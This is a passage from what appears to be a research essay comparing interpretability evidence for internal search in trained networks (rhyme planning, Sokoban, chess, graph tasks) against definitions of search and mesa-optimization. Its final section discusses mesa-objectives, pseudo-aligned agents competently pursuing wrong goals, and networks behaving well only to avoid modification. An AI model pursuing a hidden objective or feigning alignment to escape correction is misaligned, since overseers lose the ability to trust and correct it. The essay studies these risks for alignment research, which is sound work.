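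Ma and Rui then looked for the attention heads that move the rhyme to the newline in Gemma-3-27B, and picked the five that attended most strongly from the newline to the last word. They changed only the last word's activation, recorded what these heads would then output at the newline, and pasted that output into an otherwise unaltered run. The next line took the new rhyme 57% of the time, which is 90% of the effect of replacing the newline's whole activation at the best layer. Patching randomly chosen heads had no effect. These are good controls, but all the patching used only five pairs of first lines, and results varied widely between pairs.

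The scoring considers only how the line ends, so it can't show whether the newline in Gemma-3-27B holds a chosen word, as in Haiku, or only the sound to rhyme with. The five heads may only copy that sound to a position that later tokens attend to. Maar and colleagues found that this model's steered lines led towards the new rhyme about as well as its normal lines led towards the old one, which is evidence that it adapts the words before the rhyme.

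### Sources of the disagreement

Some of the disagreement is only about labels. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning universal, partly because steering at the last word changes the rhyme in every model. Ma and Rui got much the same result at the last word in most of their models. Their definition of a planning site covers any position where patching redirects the rhyme, which includes the last word. But they describe these models as conditioning on the rhyme word, and stress that only Gemma-3-27B uses the newline. The two studies agree on whether the newline is used in each model they both tested.

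The studies also set different standards for backward planning. Maar and colleagues test whether the earlier words favour the right rhyme more than chance, so a small effect in the last two words is enough. Hanna and Ameisen use a harder test, in which a steered line must suit the new rhyme better than the original line does. Both studies included Qwen3 models, and their results are compatible if those models prepare for a rhyme only shortly before reaching it, as phrases like "in the night" also suggest.

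Model size explains some of the remaining differences between models, since most measures of planning improve with it. But it can't explain why steering at the newline affects Gemma2 9B while patching there has no effect on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Some unidentified feature of the Gemma models' architecture or training must also matter. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage planning because it always supplies the correct earlier words. Bachmann and Nagarajan had given the same explanation for their networks' failure on star-shaped graphs.

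The choice of features also affects the result. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, repeated the injection experiment on four small open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Lindsey and colleagues had found their features by tracing back from the finished rhyme. Jacopin had no such tool for these transcoders and picked features by the words whose logits they raise. When these features were injected at the newline, the model wrote the corresponding word immediately. In Gemma 2 2B, the injected word opened the line in 703 of 720 samples, while the rhyme did not change. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", where "around" was the injected word and "out" fits the original rhyme.

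A feature that means "write this word now" is a poor test of whether the model can hold a word for later. Jacopin therefore also replaced the newline's entire activation in Gemma 2 2B, at every layer, with the activation from a poem that differed only in the rhyme word just before the newline. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch, a difference that chance could easily produce. The model is therefore unlikely to store its plan for the rhyme at the newline in a form the features don't capture.

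The position of the intervention can change the conclusion. Jacopin's *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) originally presented results on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B as a replication of the Haiku finding. Its prompts stopped just before the rhyme word, and the intervention worked only at that last token, with no words left to plan before the rhyme. A correction added in July states that intervening at the newline has no effect in these models.

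Jacopin found that Maar and colleagues' steering vectors range in length from 4.0 in one Llama model to 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B, so the same multiplier of 1.5 disturbs some models far more than others. This weakens comparisons of how strongly different models respond to steering. It probably doesn't affect the finding about the newline in Gemma3 27B, because Ma and Rui got the same result with patching, which has no strength setting.

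### Two candidates, but no sign of comparing lines

The best evidence that a model chooses between alternative rhyme words comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its representations of "rabbit" and "habit" are both active before it begins the line, and weakening the one for "rabbit" leads it to end the line with "habit" instead. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as "considering multiple alternatives".

The experiments don't show why the model chooses "rabbit" over "habit". The simplest explanation is that the first line supports "rabbit" more strongly. Both words fit the sound of "grab it", but only "rabbit" goes with "carrot". The model could add up such associations without any information about the line that either word would lead to. A program that evaluated the candidates by their consequences would draft a line for each, or at least estimate how good a line ending in each word could be, and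 then keep the better candidate.

In the Sokoban agent, a wall at the far end of a route weakens the route's first step. Nobody has reported a comparable effect in Haiku, in which a candidate rhyme word would weaken because no good line leads to it. The published injections suggest that the model doesn't check its candidates very strictly. When "green" was injected after a first line ending in "light", the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which is fluent but doesn't rhyme. This is only weak evidence that no check exists, because a strong injection might override a check that normally works.

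One could test this by adding a condition to the prompt that makes one candidate hard to use, such as requiring the second line to be a four-word question. If the features for that candidate weakened at the newline, before the model had written any of that line, this would suggest that the model takes the coming line into account when it chooses. The condition has to come before the couplet because later tokens can't affect the activations at the newline. If the model changes its choice after the line begins, it must do so at later positions.

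## Do these procedures count as search? Definitions tested on the six cases

Claude 3.5 Haiku's choice of "rabbit" over "habit" counts as search if search only means having alternatives and settling on one. If search also requires comparing the lines that each word would lead to, nobody knows whether the choice qualifies. The other networks raise similar difficulties, so the table lists what researchers have shown about each before any label is applied. "Presumably" marks a step that fits the evidence but that nobody has isolated.

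| | Tree paths | Reachability | Shortest paths | Sokoban | Chess | Couplets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it represent alternatives it doesn't take? | Yes, stretches of path | Yes, presumably as sets of vertices | Edges at the current vertex; whole routes unknown | Yes, pieces of route | Yes, follow-ups to two moves | In one Haiku couplet; otherwise unknown |
| Does it score them? | Only in the fallback, by whether they have children | Presumably pass or fail | Presumably by distance | Yes, by strength of activation | Every move gets a logit; unknown whether this reflects outcomes | Unknown |
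| Does the score decide? | In part, on long paths | Presumably | Unknown | Yes, square by square | Yes, but general preferences also feed into it | Unknown |
| Is the goal a replaceable input? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Target squares yes, type of goal no | No | Yes, the rhyme |
| Does extra computation help? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Unknown without the external search | Unknown |
| Nearest textbook algorithm | Backward chaining | Repeated squaring | Greedy best-first search | Bidirectional search | Minimax | None close |
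| Main departure | Joins stored stretches; climbs again for every output | Merges are incomplete | No frontier | Routes for single boxes, not whole positions | No sign of a tree of positions | No sign of comparing lines |

Most of the unknowns about extra computation are there because researchers can't simply leave a transformer running, as they can the Sokoban agent.

The ability to accept different goals is a poor sign that a network is searching. The tree network accepts any leaf as its goal, but its climb from that leaf involves no choices. Leela's network compares possible moves, yet its input can't specify any goal other than winning.

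### Matching a named algorithm

In practice, researchers often begin by asking whether a network runs an algorithm that already has a name. Sometimes it does. He, Jenne and colleagues (2026), in *MINAR*, studied a graph neural network, in which every vertex of the input graph has its own vector and updates it from its neighbours' vectors. They trained the network to compute distances from a source vertex. The textbook Bellman–Ford algorithm does this by repeating

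$$d_v \leftarrow \min_{u \in N(v)} \{d_u + w_{u,v}\}$$

where d is a vertex's estimated distance, N(v) is the set of v's neighbours and w is the weight of an edge. The team found a part of the network with only 10 parameters that carries out two rounds of this rule, the smallest implementation that theory allows. On its own, this part did as well as the whole network, and without it the network failed completely.

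The match is convincing, but the designers made it likely by building every layer to take a minimum over neighbours and by penalising unnecessary weights during training. None of the six networks in the table had as much of an algorithm built in.

Without that help, a researcher who looks for textbook algorithms can miss search in an unfamiliar form. For example, FAR.AI's first verdict on the Sokoban agent was negative because the team was looking for separate plans with values attached and missed the competing pieces of route.

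The answer also depends on the textbook. CompCogNeuro, an online text on computational neuroscience, treats constraint satisfaction as a form of search. In one version, the units of a recurrent network influence each other over many rounds until they settle into a state that satisfies most of the constraints. Its example is a Hopfield network, an early recurrent design, which found good solutions to the travelling salesman problem. The competition between directions in the Sokoban agent looks more like this than like a bidirectional search over whole positions, but only partly, because the agent also grows its routes outward from boxes and targets.

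The opposite error is to count a procedure as search just because it shares a name or an output with a search algorithm. The term "backward chaining" leads to this error in two of the six cases. The tree network's climb involves no choice, and nobody has shown a chain of steps behind Haiku's couplet.

He and colleagues found an especially clear example when they trained a network on two tasks at once. One was again to compute distances. The other, which they labelled breadth-first search, was to predict which vertices the source can reach. The network got every reachability answer right on test graphs of up to 200 vertices, although its training graphs had at most six. Yet it did not spread a "reached" mark from vertex to vertex, as breadth-first search would. It computed the distance and then applied

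$$\text{output} = 2.6463 - 0.2927\,d$$

where d is the network's internal value for the distance. A positive output presumably means "reachable", so the network calls a vertex reachable if d is below about 9. Vertices other than the source start with a placeholder distance of 1,000, and those that the source can't reach stay far above the threshold.

Breadth-first search determines which vertices are reachable without using edge weights, but this rule depends on them. According to the formula, a heavy enough edge should make the network classify a reachable vertex as unreachable, even though its accuracy on the test set was perfect.

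### Results, states and steps

Whether a network performs breadth-first search therefore depends partly on how closely its intermediate steps must match the algorithm's. On the nine-vertex chain used earlier, breadth-first search from vertex 1 has discovered {1, 2} after one round, {1, 2, 3} after two, {1, …, 5} after four and all nine vertices after eight. Ideal doubling produces the same four sets in four layers.

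Doubling gives the same final answers as breadth-first search. The sets read out at vertex 1 after each layer are also sets that breadth-first search passes through, although doubling skips some rounds. The two procedures differ in how they build these sets, since breadth-first search follows single edges and doubling joins two stored sets.

The real reachability networks differ from both because their merges are incomplete. The description "it computes reachability" is enough to predict such a network's answers on graphs like those in training, but a researcher needs a description of the steps to predict where it fails.

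Defining an algorithm may require choosing a level of description. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, report that attempts to define one without reference to any level lead to pathological results. They also cite work showing that one algorithm can correspond to many circuits and one circuit to several algorithms. So the claim that a network implements breadth-first search is incomplete unless it specifies the level, and so is the claim that it doesn't.

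### Candidates scored by an internal objective

The 2019 definition by Hubinger and colleagues doesn't name any algorithms. It requires candidates, an explicitly represented objective and an output chosen for its score. Hubinger explained this focus in a 2021 AXRP interview. If a model looks through a large space and picks by some criterion, he argued, a lot of selection goes into meeting that criterion, so the criterion becomes "an objective of sorts" and people should care what it is.

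The tree network does not meet the definition, because its climb uses the goal without comparing candidates, and its fallback compares candidates but makes little use of the goal.

The reachability network probably counts as an optimizer, if it does pick a child of the start vertex whose set contains the goal, since breadth-first search counts as one with the same pass-or-fail test. This result is slightly uncomfortable because it would make a six-layer network that can only find the next step in small graphs a clearer optimizer than Leela's network, which plays strong chess. Leela's network has candidate moves, but nobody has found a representation of how good the resulting positions are. The shortest-path network would also count if it works like the Spectral Line Navigator, but whether it does is uncertain.

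Whether the Sokoban agent counts depends on the meaning of "explicitly represented". No separate part of the network holds its objective, so the agent is a doubtful case under the written definition. By the reasoning in the interview it should count, because the pressure to connect determines which routes survive.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) uses a shorter definition, in which search means evaluating a number of candidates before returning the best one, with no explicit objective required. The Sokoban agent settles on a direction while its routes are still growing, so it never evaluates finished candidates. That alone doesn't seem to disqualify it, because A* also leaves most of its paths unfinished and is accepted as search.

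### Selection and control

The best-known objection to the 2019 definition is that it leaves out systems that pursue a target effectively without comparing candidates. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) argues that "optimization" covers two kinds of process. A selection process can try any candidate directly, get feedback on its quality and then try another, and only the final output matters. A control process gets one attempt. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which flies a single path and continually corrects its course. Every correction matters, and the objective need not be stored anywhere in the missile.

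A control process can contain a selection process. A chess program controls a real game, where it can't take moves back, by selecting among imagined moves.

From the outside, the six networks are mostly controllers, since they commit to one move, vertex or word at a time. Inside, they differ:

- The Spectral Line Navigator, the proposed account of the shortest-path network, behaves much like the missile, since it never tries out a route.
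- The tree network resembles the more advanced missiles that Demski imagines, which have a simple model of the world and a represented objective but calculate their course by formula.
- The reachability network presumably ends with a filter, which accepts some children of the start vertex and rejects others. Demski calls a filter the most basic example of selection, with limited power because it allows only one round.
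- The Sokoban agent can run a route into a wall and drop it without having pushed a box, which is the main advantage of selection. It is still not a clean example, because routes suppress each other, so a candidate's strength depends on what else the network is holding.
- Leela's network represents follow-ups to two moves without playing either, which looks like selection. How it assesses them remains unclear.
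- In Haiku, the chosen rhyme word acts as a target while the model writes the line, which is control. Whether the model chose that word by selection is unknown.

Demski had trouble drawing the boundary himself. He considered defining selection by perfect feedback, by choices that don't affect later choices, and by whether only the end result matters, but found exceptions to each. Evolution, for instance, is selection in his sense even though it has to work with living organisms along the way. He came to suspect that the distinction may apply more to ways of analysing a system than to systems themselves, and said he remained somewhat confused.

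One defence of the 2019 paper's focus on selection is that a selector should keep choosing high-scoring outputs on unfamiliar inputs, whereas a controller is more likely to stop working. The six cases offer little support for this, and learned selection can apparently be as limited to its training range as learned control. The reachability network trained on short look-aheads failed on longer ones, and the Sokoban agent failed on large boards however long it had to prepare.

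### Movement towards a target

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to move from a broad range of starting states to a much smaller set of target states, even when disturbed along the way. The definition does not depend on the system's internal procedure.

His first example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. It keeps adjusting an estimate x to reduce (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the estimate mid-run, later steps correct it and the program still arrives at 1.414. Most programs would crash or return a wrong answer after such a change. Builders working on a house also form an optimizing system together with their materials, because they will replace a wall that someone removes overnight. Billiard balls in motion do not, since moving one ball changes where they all come to rest.

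Editing activations is much like overwriting a variable, so Flint's definition suggests an experiment on the Sokoban agent. A researcher could erase its plan once, give it extra ticks and see whether the plan comes back. FAR.AI's reset experiment doesn't test this, because it erased the accumulated contents of the channels at every step, which left the network no time to recover. FAR.AI came closer with a level in which it started the network in an artificial state, with two nearly finished routes. The network completed both routes and settled on one.

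For the transformers, the answer depends on what is included in the system. Flint says that a network which identifies faces in a single forward pass is not an optimizing system, and a single pass through the tree or chess network seems no different. Leela's network together with a board and a weaker opponent would count as one, because the combination tends to reach won positions from many starting points. Flint accepts such consequences, and compares asking which part does the optimizing to asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

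That is a reasonable position, but it doesn't help to decide what happens inside the network. NicholasKees and janus (2022) object in *Searching for Search* that applying the idea of convergence to the computation itself would make an image classifier count as an optimizer, since it narrows a huge variety of images, layer by layer, to one label. They doubt that this is the kind of optimization people worry about.

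In a review posted under Flint's essay, the reviewer objects that the definition is too broad in another way, because it amounts to what mathematicians call an attractor and covers spreading bacteria and runaway global warming. The reviewer thinks the ability to learn matters in AI because it lets a system reach a goal in many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in.

Flint's essay anticipates part of this by acknowledging the link with attractors and not claiming that every optimizing system is an agent. It also grades systems by how many kinds of disturbance they withstand and by whether a tiny change can give them a new target. For example, changing a few memory cells can retarget a robot that moves a vase, but a ball rolling into a valley is harder to retarget. These grades are probably more useful for the six networks than the yes-or-no definition.

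### Search as a matter of degree

*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post from a training programme for alignment researchers, also drops the yes-or-no question of whether a network searches. It compares a network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move. With no time for a tree search, the grandmaster relies on heuristics shaped by years of slower searching. The post predicts that networks will use a messy stack of heuristics with some elements of search, and that stronger models will have more of these elements. It argues that repeating the same clean step in layer after layer would waste a transformer's limited space.

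The post predicts that networks trained on chess, mazes or the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable items within a weight limit) will not learn to apply one procedure over and over. Leela's network, which combines short look-ahead with general preferences such as king safety, fits this prediction well.

The smaller transformers fit this definition badly. The tree network learned the same climbing step separately in several layers, and the reachability network learned to merge sets in successive layers. The Sokoban agent applies the same kernels repeatedly, but it is recurrent, and the post exempts more recurrent architectures.

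A commenter on the post had argued that a transformer with enough layers for the knapsack problem would learn the standard step-by-step algorithm, and that one with too few might learn an approximation. The tree network fits this pattern on a different task, using a clean climb for short paths and a patched-up one for long paths. One of the post's authors replied that finding the standard algorithm in a knapsack network would change his view "quite a bit". The tree result should probably change it somewhat too, although a network trained on one task has more room for repetition than a language model.

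The weakness of treating search as a matter of degree is that nobody has a way to measure the degree. The post suggests that GPT-2 does a bit of mesa-optimization, GPT-3 a bit more and GPT-4 more still, but offers no measure.

In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus describe search, at the most general level, as shrinking a large space of candidates to one that meets some criteria. Finding one solution among 2^N candidates counts as N bits of optimization, and they propose asking where those bits come from. Much of the shrinking may happen before any candidates are compared. For example, chess masters remember groups of pieces as single units, which helps them only with positions that could occur in real games.

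The candidates may also be constraints instead of solutions. A chess player might look for threats, since each threat rules out every plan that fails to meet it. The negative values in the Sokoban agent work somewhat like this, ruling out a branch without the network having to build each complete plan that uses it.

This account describes the tree network well. Each fork has two children, so picking the right one requires one bit of information. The network gets that bit from the backward direction it learned in training.

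NicholasKees and janus also warned that an experiment tends to test a narrower hypothesis than the one researchers care about. FAR.AI's failed attempt two years later to read a plan's value with a probe is a good example.

Their general description is still loose, and they don't present it as a finished definition. By this count, a classifier that picks one of 1,024 labels performs ten bits of optimization, ten times as many as the tree network at a fork. CompCogNeuro is even looser. It calls planning, learning, inference and evolution search, and its "inference" includes finding the best interpretation of a stimulus, which is what a classifier does. It denies that this is an empty tautology, since all these processes face a number of combinations that grows exponentially. That is a fair point about what they share, but it can't help distinguish one trained network from another.

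*Searching for Searching for Search* (2024) warns of the opposite risk, that a definition may be too narrow to include the kind of search a network uses. It suggests looking for component steps instead of search as a whole. The comparison table above roughly follows this approach, and a procedure can meet the criteria in some rows but not others.

### A lookup table, a thermostat and a classifier

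A definition of search should exclude systems that plainly don't search. Two examples are the lookup table for the eight-vertex graph, which stores a single move for each of S, A and D, and a thermostat, which compares the room's temperature with a set value and switches the heater on or off. The following table applies each definition to these two systems and, for comparison, to an image classifier and the Sokoban agent. The sources discuss only a few of these cases, so most entries apply their wording to cases they don't discuss.

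| Definition | Lookup table | Thermostat | Classifier | Sokoban agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named search algorithm, judged by steps | No | No | No | No |
| Candidates scored by an explicit objective | No | No | Generally no | Disputed |
| Demski's selection | No | No | Doubtful | Largely |
| Demski's control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Flint's optimizing system | Yes, with its graph | Yes, with its room | No | Yes, with its board |
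| Heuristics with elements of search | No | No | Slightly, at most | Yes |
| Shrinking a space of candidates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The thermostat meets one requirement of the 2019 definition, since a real one stores its target temperature, but it fails overall because it never considers alternatives. Demski classifies it as control.

The lookup table fits Flint's definition because the table and the graph together move towards G from many starting points, even though all the comparing of routes happened before the table was written. If someone moves the agent to A, D or S while it is following the table, it still reaches G. If it is moved to B, it stops because the table has no entry for B. With further entries for B, E and F, the agent would recover from every displacement except one to C, the dead end. The thermostat ranks even higher on Flint's scale because turning a dial gives it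 a new target.

If search only means narrowing a set of candidates, all four systems qualify. Asking where the information used for narrowing comes from helps rule out the lookup table, because that information comes from whoever filled it in. It helps less with ruling out the classifier, which does its narrowing at run time.

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* faces a similar problem. It concedes that attention might technically count as search, since attention scans many inputs and gives some more weight, but calls this an unhelpful way to think about transformers.

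The classifier is the hardest of these systems to exclude, even under stricter definitions. It gives each possible label a logit and returns the label with the highest, which one could describe as scoring candidates and choosing the best. The policy head of Leela's network does the same with legal moves, so the logits alone can't show that the network searches. The chess case is interesting because the logit of a move depends on activations at the square of a later move.

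This suggests a further requirement, that the network should work out something about where a candidate leads and that the result should be able to change its choice. The lookup table, the thermostat and the classifier all fail this. The Sokoban agent meets it, because a blocked route weakens its own first step. The reachability network presumably meets it too. Leela's network meets it in part, since researchers don't know whether the signal from the later square reflects how good the resulting position is. The tree network's climb does not meet it, and its fallback meets it only in a minimal sense, by checking whether a child has children. It is unknown whether Haiku meets it.

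The requirement suits planning better than optimization in general. The program that finds the square root of two would fail it, because its candidates are numbers, which don't lead to further steps. This matters little for the six networks, because each chooses a step that affects later ones.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva's method could avoid some of these disputes, because it tests whether two networks use the same procedure without anyone having to describe that procedure. It starts by making variants of each network. The researcher changes components that play no part in the behaviour under study, so each variant should still work in the same way as the original. The next question is whether the first network's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the second network. (The measure is how well a linear transformation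 can turn one set of representations into the other.)

If both networks use the same procedure, the second network should be closer about half the time. If they use different procedures, the variant should nearly always be closer. The test runs in both directions, n times each, and s counts how often a network's own variant is at least as close. The score is

$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

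With the same procedure, each direction adds about n/2 to s, so s/n and the score are both close to 1. With different procedures, s/n approaches 2 and the score falls to zero.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers whose procedures they had written by hand and therefore knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10. Four of the procedures sort the list first and two rely on counting. The team made 100 variants of each, and every network solved the task with at least 96% accuracy. Networks with the same procedure had high congruity. Different sorting procedures scored 0.43 with each other on average, while sorting and counting scored 0.01. The scores therefore show that two ways of sorting are more alike than sorting and counting, a difference of degree that matching each network to a named algorithm can't show.

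Sun and Toneva then compared language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on a task where the model has to complete a sentence with the right person's name. Earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. Two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly close to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva can only guess why.

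Applying the method to graph search would require reference networks. A researcher could set one transformer's weights by hand to perform breadth-first search and another's to perform repeated squaring, then measure which of them the trained reachability network resembles more. Researchers could then classify the network by measurement instead of arguing over what to call its procedure, and they could see if it matched neither algorithm.

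To make variants of a trained network, however, researchers must already know which components matter for the task, so they have to do much of the interpretation first. Similar representations might also mean only that two networks encode the graph in a similar way, while performing different steps on it. Even if two networks did share a procedure, this would settle whether one of them searches only if people already agreed about the other. Breadth-first search could serve as the agreed example for graphs, but for rhyming couplets, nobody has yet built a network that everyone agrees searches.

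## What arguments about mesa-optimizers require of a learned procedure

Whether a network searches matters for AI safety only where an argument depends on it. Writers on mesa-optimizers use the word "search" in at least five arguments: that a network may pursue an objective other than the training objective, that it may competently pursue the wrong goal in new situations, that training favours search, that a network may behave well only to avoid modification, and that researchers could align a network by giving its search a new goal. Each argument depends on a different property of the network's internal procedure, and some don't depend on search at all.

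### A ranking that nobody specified

Hubinger and colleagues write the relation between the training objective and the mesa-objective as two maximizations, one inside the other:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right] \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\right]$$

Training selects a network's parameters by how well the resulting policy, a rule for choosing actions, scores on the base objective. The mesa-objective affects that score only through the policy, so two mesa-objectives that produce the same behaviour in training score equally well. Seeking the exit and seeking the green arrow are two such objectives in the mazes Hubinger described.

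This argument requires the second equation to hold at least roughly. Something in the network has to rank options, and the ranking has to determine the output. An observer can describe any system as if it had an objective, which the 2019 paper calls a behavioural objective. For a bottle cap, that objective is just to behave like a bottle cap, and describing the cap this way yields no new predictions.

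In the graph tasks, the goal vertex is part of the input and changes from one example to the next, so it isn't an objective stored in the network. The weights contain a fixed rule for using whichever vertex appears in the goal position, and a mismatch would have to be in this rule. For the reachability network, the rule is presumably to prefer a child of the start vertex whose reachable set contains the goal.

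If someone wanted shortest routes from the reachability network, its detours would be a fault in the training objective, which counted them as correct. Hubinger and colleagues call this an outer alignment failure, and use "inner alignment" only for the gap between the training objective and the mesa-objective. An inner mismatch requires a rule that fits the training objective on all the training graphs but not on others. The tree network could have such a rule, because its goal was always a leaf in training. Giving it a goal halfway down the tree would show whether its procedure depends on the goal being a leaf. Even if it failed this test, the failure would be a faulty lookup and not the pursuit of a different objective, because its climb doesn't rank anything.

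The Sokoban agent, which FAR.AI's researchers call a mesa-optimizer, fits the argument better. Its reward penalised the number of steps, but the agent ranks pieces of route by how early and how strongly they connect, which is a real but harmless mismatch.

Leela's chess network looks ahead when it ranks moves, but its general preferences can override the line it finds. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they assume search provides enough structure to expect a coherent objective, but that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. Leela's network is a reason to doubt that partial search is sufficient, because its choices don't seem to follow from one consistent standard for judging positions.

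### Red doors, keys and chests

A wrong objective becomes dangerous when a system pursues it competently. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training an agent in mazes where every door is red, rewarding it for reaching a door, and then moving it to mazes with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors. The agent may go to the doors, fail to do anything useful, or reliably find its way to the red objects. In the last case, its abilities have carried over but its goal hasn't. They call a system pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the training objective on the training data but not elsewhere.

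The argument requires an agent that can pursue a goal flexibly, which doesn't necessarily involve search. Matthew Barnett makes this objection in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* In his example, an agent moves around a maze, picks up keys and earns its reward by opening chests. If keys are scarce and chests are plentiful during training, going to the nearest key is a good way to earn reward, and a simple feedforward network can learn the rule of following the wall until a key is in sight and then moving towards it. If keys later outnumber chests, the agent will keep collecting keys that it can't use. It is only applying a heuristic, though an observer might conclude that it searches for plans with as many keys as possible.

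Barnett also points out that the 2019 definition seems to exclude humans, who are supposed to be the standard example of mesa-optimizers. He thinks that people usually consider three or four alternatives at most, and that their choices depend mostly on the heuristics that suggest those alternatives. He prefers to speak of "malign generalization", in which a system does something so bad in deployment that its designers would have preferred it to fail completely.

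In the comments, someone asked for a realistic case of malign generalization without mesa-optimization. Barnett had no example ready and replied that humans are dangerous without being mesa-optimizers, so danger doesn't require one. The questioner had already objected that people who plan a terrorist attack surely do search through possible plans. The keys-and-chests example shows that a wrong goal doesn't require search, but it doesn't show that a simple heuristic can be competent enough to be dangerous, since an agent that follows walls would be easy to stop.

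There are also reasons to keep the narrow term. One commenter suspected that the most worrying models do search internally, at least to the extent that humans do. If so, researchers might be able to separate such models into parts, which would help with alignment. A co-author of the 2019 paper agreed that "mesa-optimization" assumes more than the practical worry requires, but thought a term without any account of goals would be too limiting, because solutions will probably depend on how agents are structured. The co-author was willing to drop the claim that agents are optimizers, but wanted to keep the claim that their goals generally differ from the reward.

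Another commenter distinguished three levels of worry. The most general is that a system may generalize badly in any way. The second is that one can sensibly describe the system as pursuing a goal other than the training goal, however it does so. The most specific is that it contains an explicit search algorithm, world model and utility function. The commenter wanted people to test proposed solutions against the middle level. That level also seems best for discussing the Sokoban agent, which clearly works towards getting boxes onto targets, whatever one calls its procedure.

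The networks in the six cases give little support to the other half of the argument, that competence carries over outside the training range. A network that stops working there, as the reachability network and the Sokoban agent did, can't competently pursue the wrong goal. But these networks had narrow training, so this result may not apply to large models, which have broad training.

### Compact programs and limited computation

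The argument that training favours search is a prediction about what networks will learn. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a post by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues based on part of their 2019 paper, gives the fullest version. They measure optimization in bits, which training can use to tune heuristics in advance or to build a system that optimizes when it runs.

Suppose that training provides P bits in total, that the environment has N different instances, and that each instance needs a completely different policy. A system that can apply x bits of its own to each instance costs f(x) bits to build. Training has to divide the remaining bits among all N instances, so the total applied to each one is

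$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

One more bit at run time adds 1 to this total and subtracts 1/N for each extra bit of training it requires. It therefore increases the total as long as it requires fewer than N extra bits of training. If it requires 1,000, for example, it increases the total with a million instances but not with 100. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. The most important is probably that every instance needs its own policy, since heuristics that work across many instances would greatly reduce the optimization needed for advance tuning.

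They also argue that training which favours short descriptions might produce a general maze-solving program even from a single long maze, because the program is shorter than the list of turns through that maze.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* replies that gradient descent barely favours short programs, if at all. The usual measure of a program's length, Kolmogorov complexity, ignores how long the program takes to run. By that measure, one of the best ways to sort a list is probably bogosort, which shuffles the list until it is in order. Human programmers like short programs because they are easy to write and analyse. A neural network has a fixed number of steps and a fixed amount of memory, and training selects whatever gives the best results within those limits. Search uses computation and memory that better heuristics could use instead.

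The post doesn't extend its conclusion to control in Demski's sense, and it allows that the conclusion may fail for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes. It also allows that evolution may have favoured search in humans because a genome has to describe a brain in relatively little space, a constraint that current networks don't have.

Part of the dispute in the comments is about the word "search", which the post limits to comparing candidates. One critic uses it for any general method that takes an objective from a broad class and returns a plan that scores well on it, even if the method evaluates very few candidates. The post's author objects that this would include Gauss–Jordan elimination, which solves a system of linear equations directly. If "search" means general problem solving, the compactness argument isn't refuted by the fact that brute-force search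 takes a lot of computation. But the argument then no longer gives reason to expect that a network will contain a list of candidates for researchers to find.

The graph networks partly support both sides. Saparov's team deliberately removed shortcuts from the balanced graphs it generated, which makes them close to the post's exception, and the network did learn a fairly general procedure on them. Merging sets also takes few consecutive steps, so a transformer can do it with a fixed amount of computation.

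But the procedure was not especially compact, because the network used incomplete merges where a short program would apply the same full merge in every layer. This is evidence against strong pressure for short descriptions, although repeating a step saves a transformer no parameters, since each layer has its own weights. The Sokoban agent does save parameters, because it reuses its weights across board positions and over time. Hubinger and colleagues list weight-sharing as one factor that favours compact solutions, and this agent has the most search-like procedure of the six. But its training and memory also differ from the others', so weight-sharing may not be the reason.

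Networks that memorised one large graph, a rough counterpart to the single maze, did not become general path-finders. But their input could not specify a different graph, so this result isn't a fair refutation of the maze example.

### Gradient descent inside a transformer

A network can also optimize without planning. Language models can learn from examples in their input without any change to their parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) proposed that the forward pass does this by running gradient descent on an error computed from the input. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea on transformers trained only to predict the next item in a sequence.

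In the simplest task, each item is a vector and the next one is $s_{t+1} = W s_t$. The matrix W is different for every sequence, so the network has to estimate it from the items so far. The hypothesis is that the network fits a linear model Φ inside its activations by reducing

$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2$$

Take the sequence 4, 2, 1, where every number is half the previous one. Starting from Φ = 0 with a step size of 0.04, one step of gradient descent gives

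$$\Phi = 0.04 \times (4 \times 2 + 2 \times 1) = 0.4$$

The prediction after 1 is then 0.4, but the right answer is 0.5. A second step would raise Φ to 0.48. One attention layer without a softmax can perform the first step. It multiplies the current number, 1, by each earlier number to get the weights 4 and 2. It then multiplies the numbers that followed, 2 and 1, by those weights and adds the results to get 10. Scaling by 0.04 gives 0.4 again.

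Trained networks with a single layer of this kind implement the step almost exactly, as one can see in their weights. Deeper ones reduce the error and also transform the inputs so that it falls faster. For ordinary transformers, with softmax and MLPs, the evidence is less direct. Probes can decode the next item more accurately from later layers, and the prediction errors of networks with three and seven layers fall almost exactly as they would after three and seven steps of the proposed algorithm. The match is more convincing because von Oswald's team tuned the algorithm to perform as well as possible, not to imitate the networks. Still, different good predictors could have similar errors on such regular sequences.

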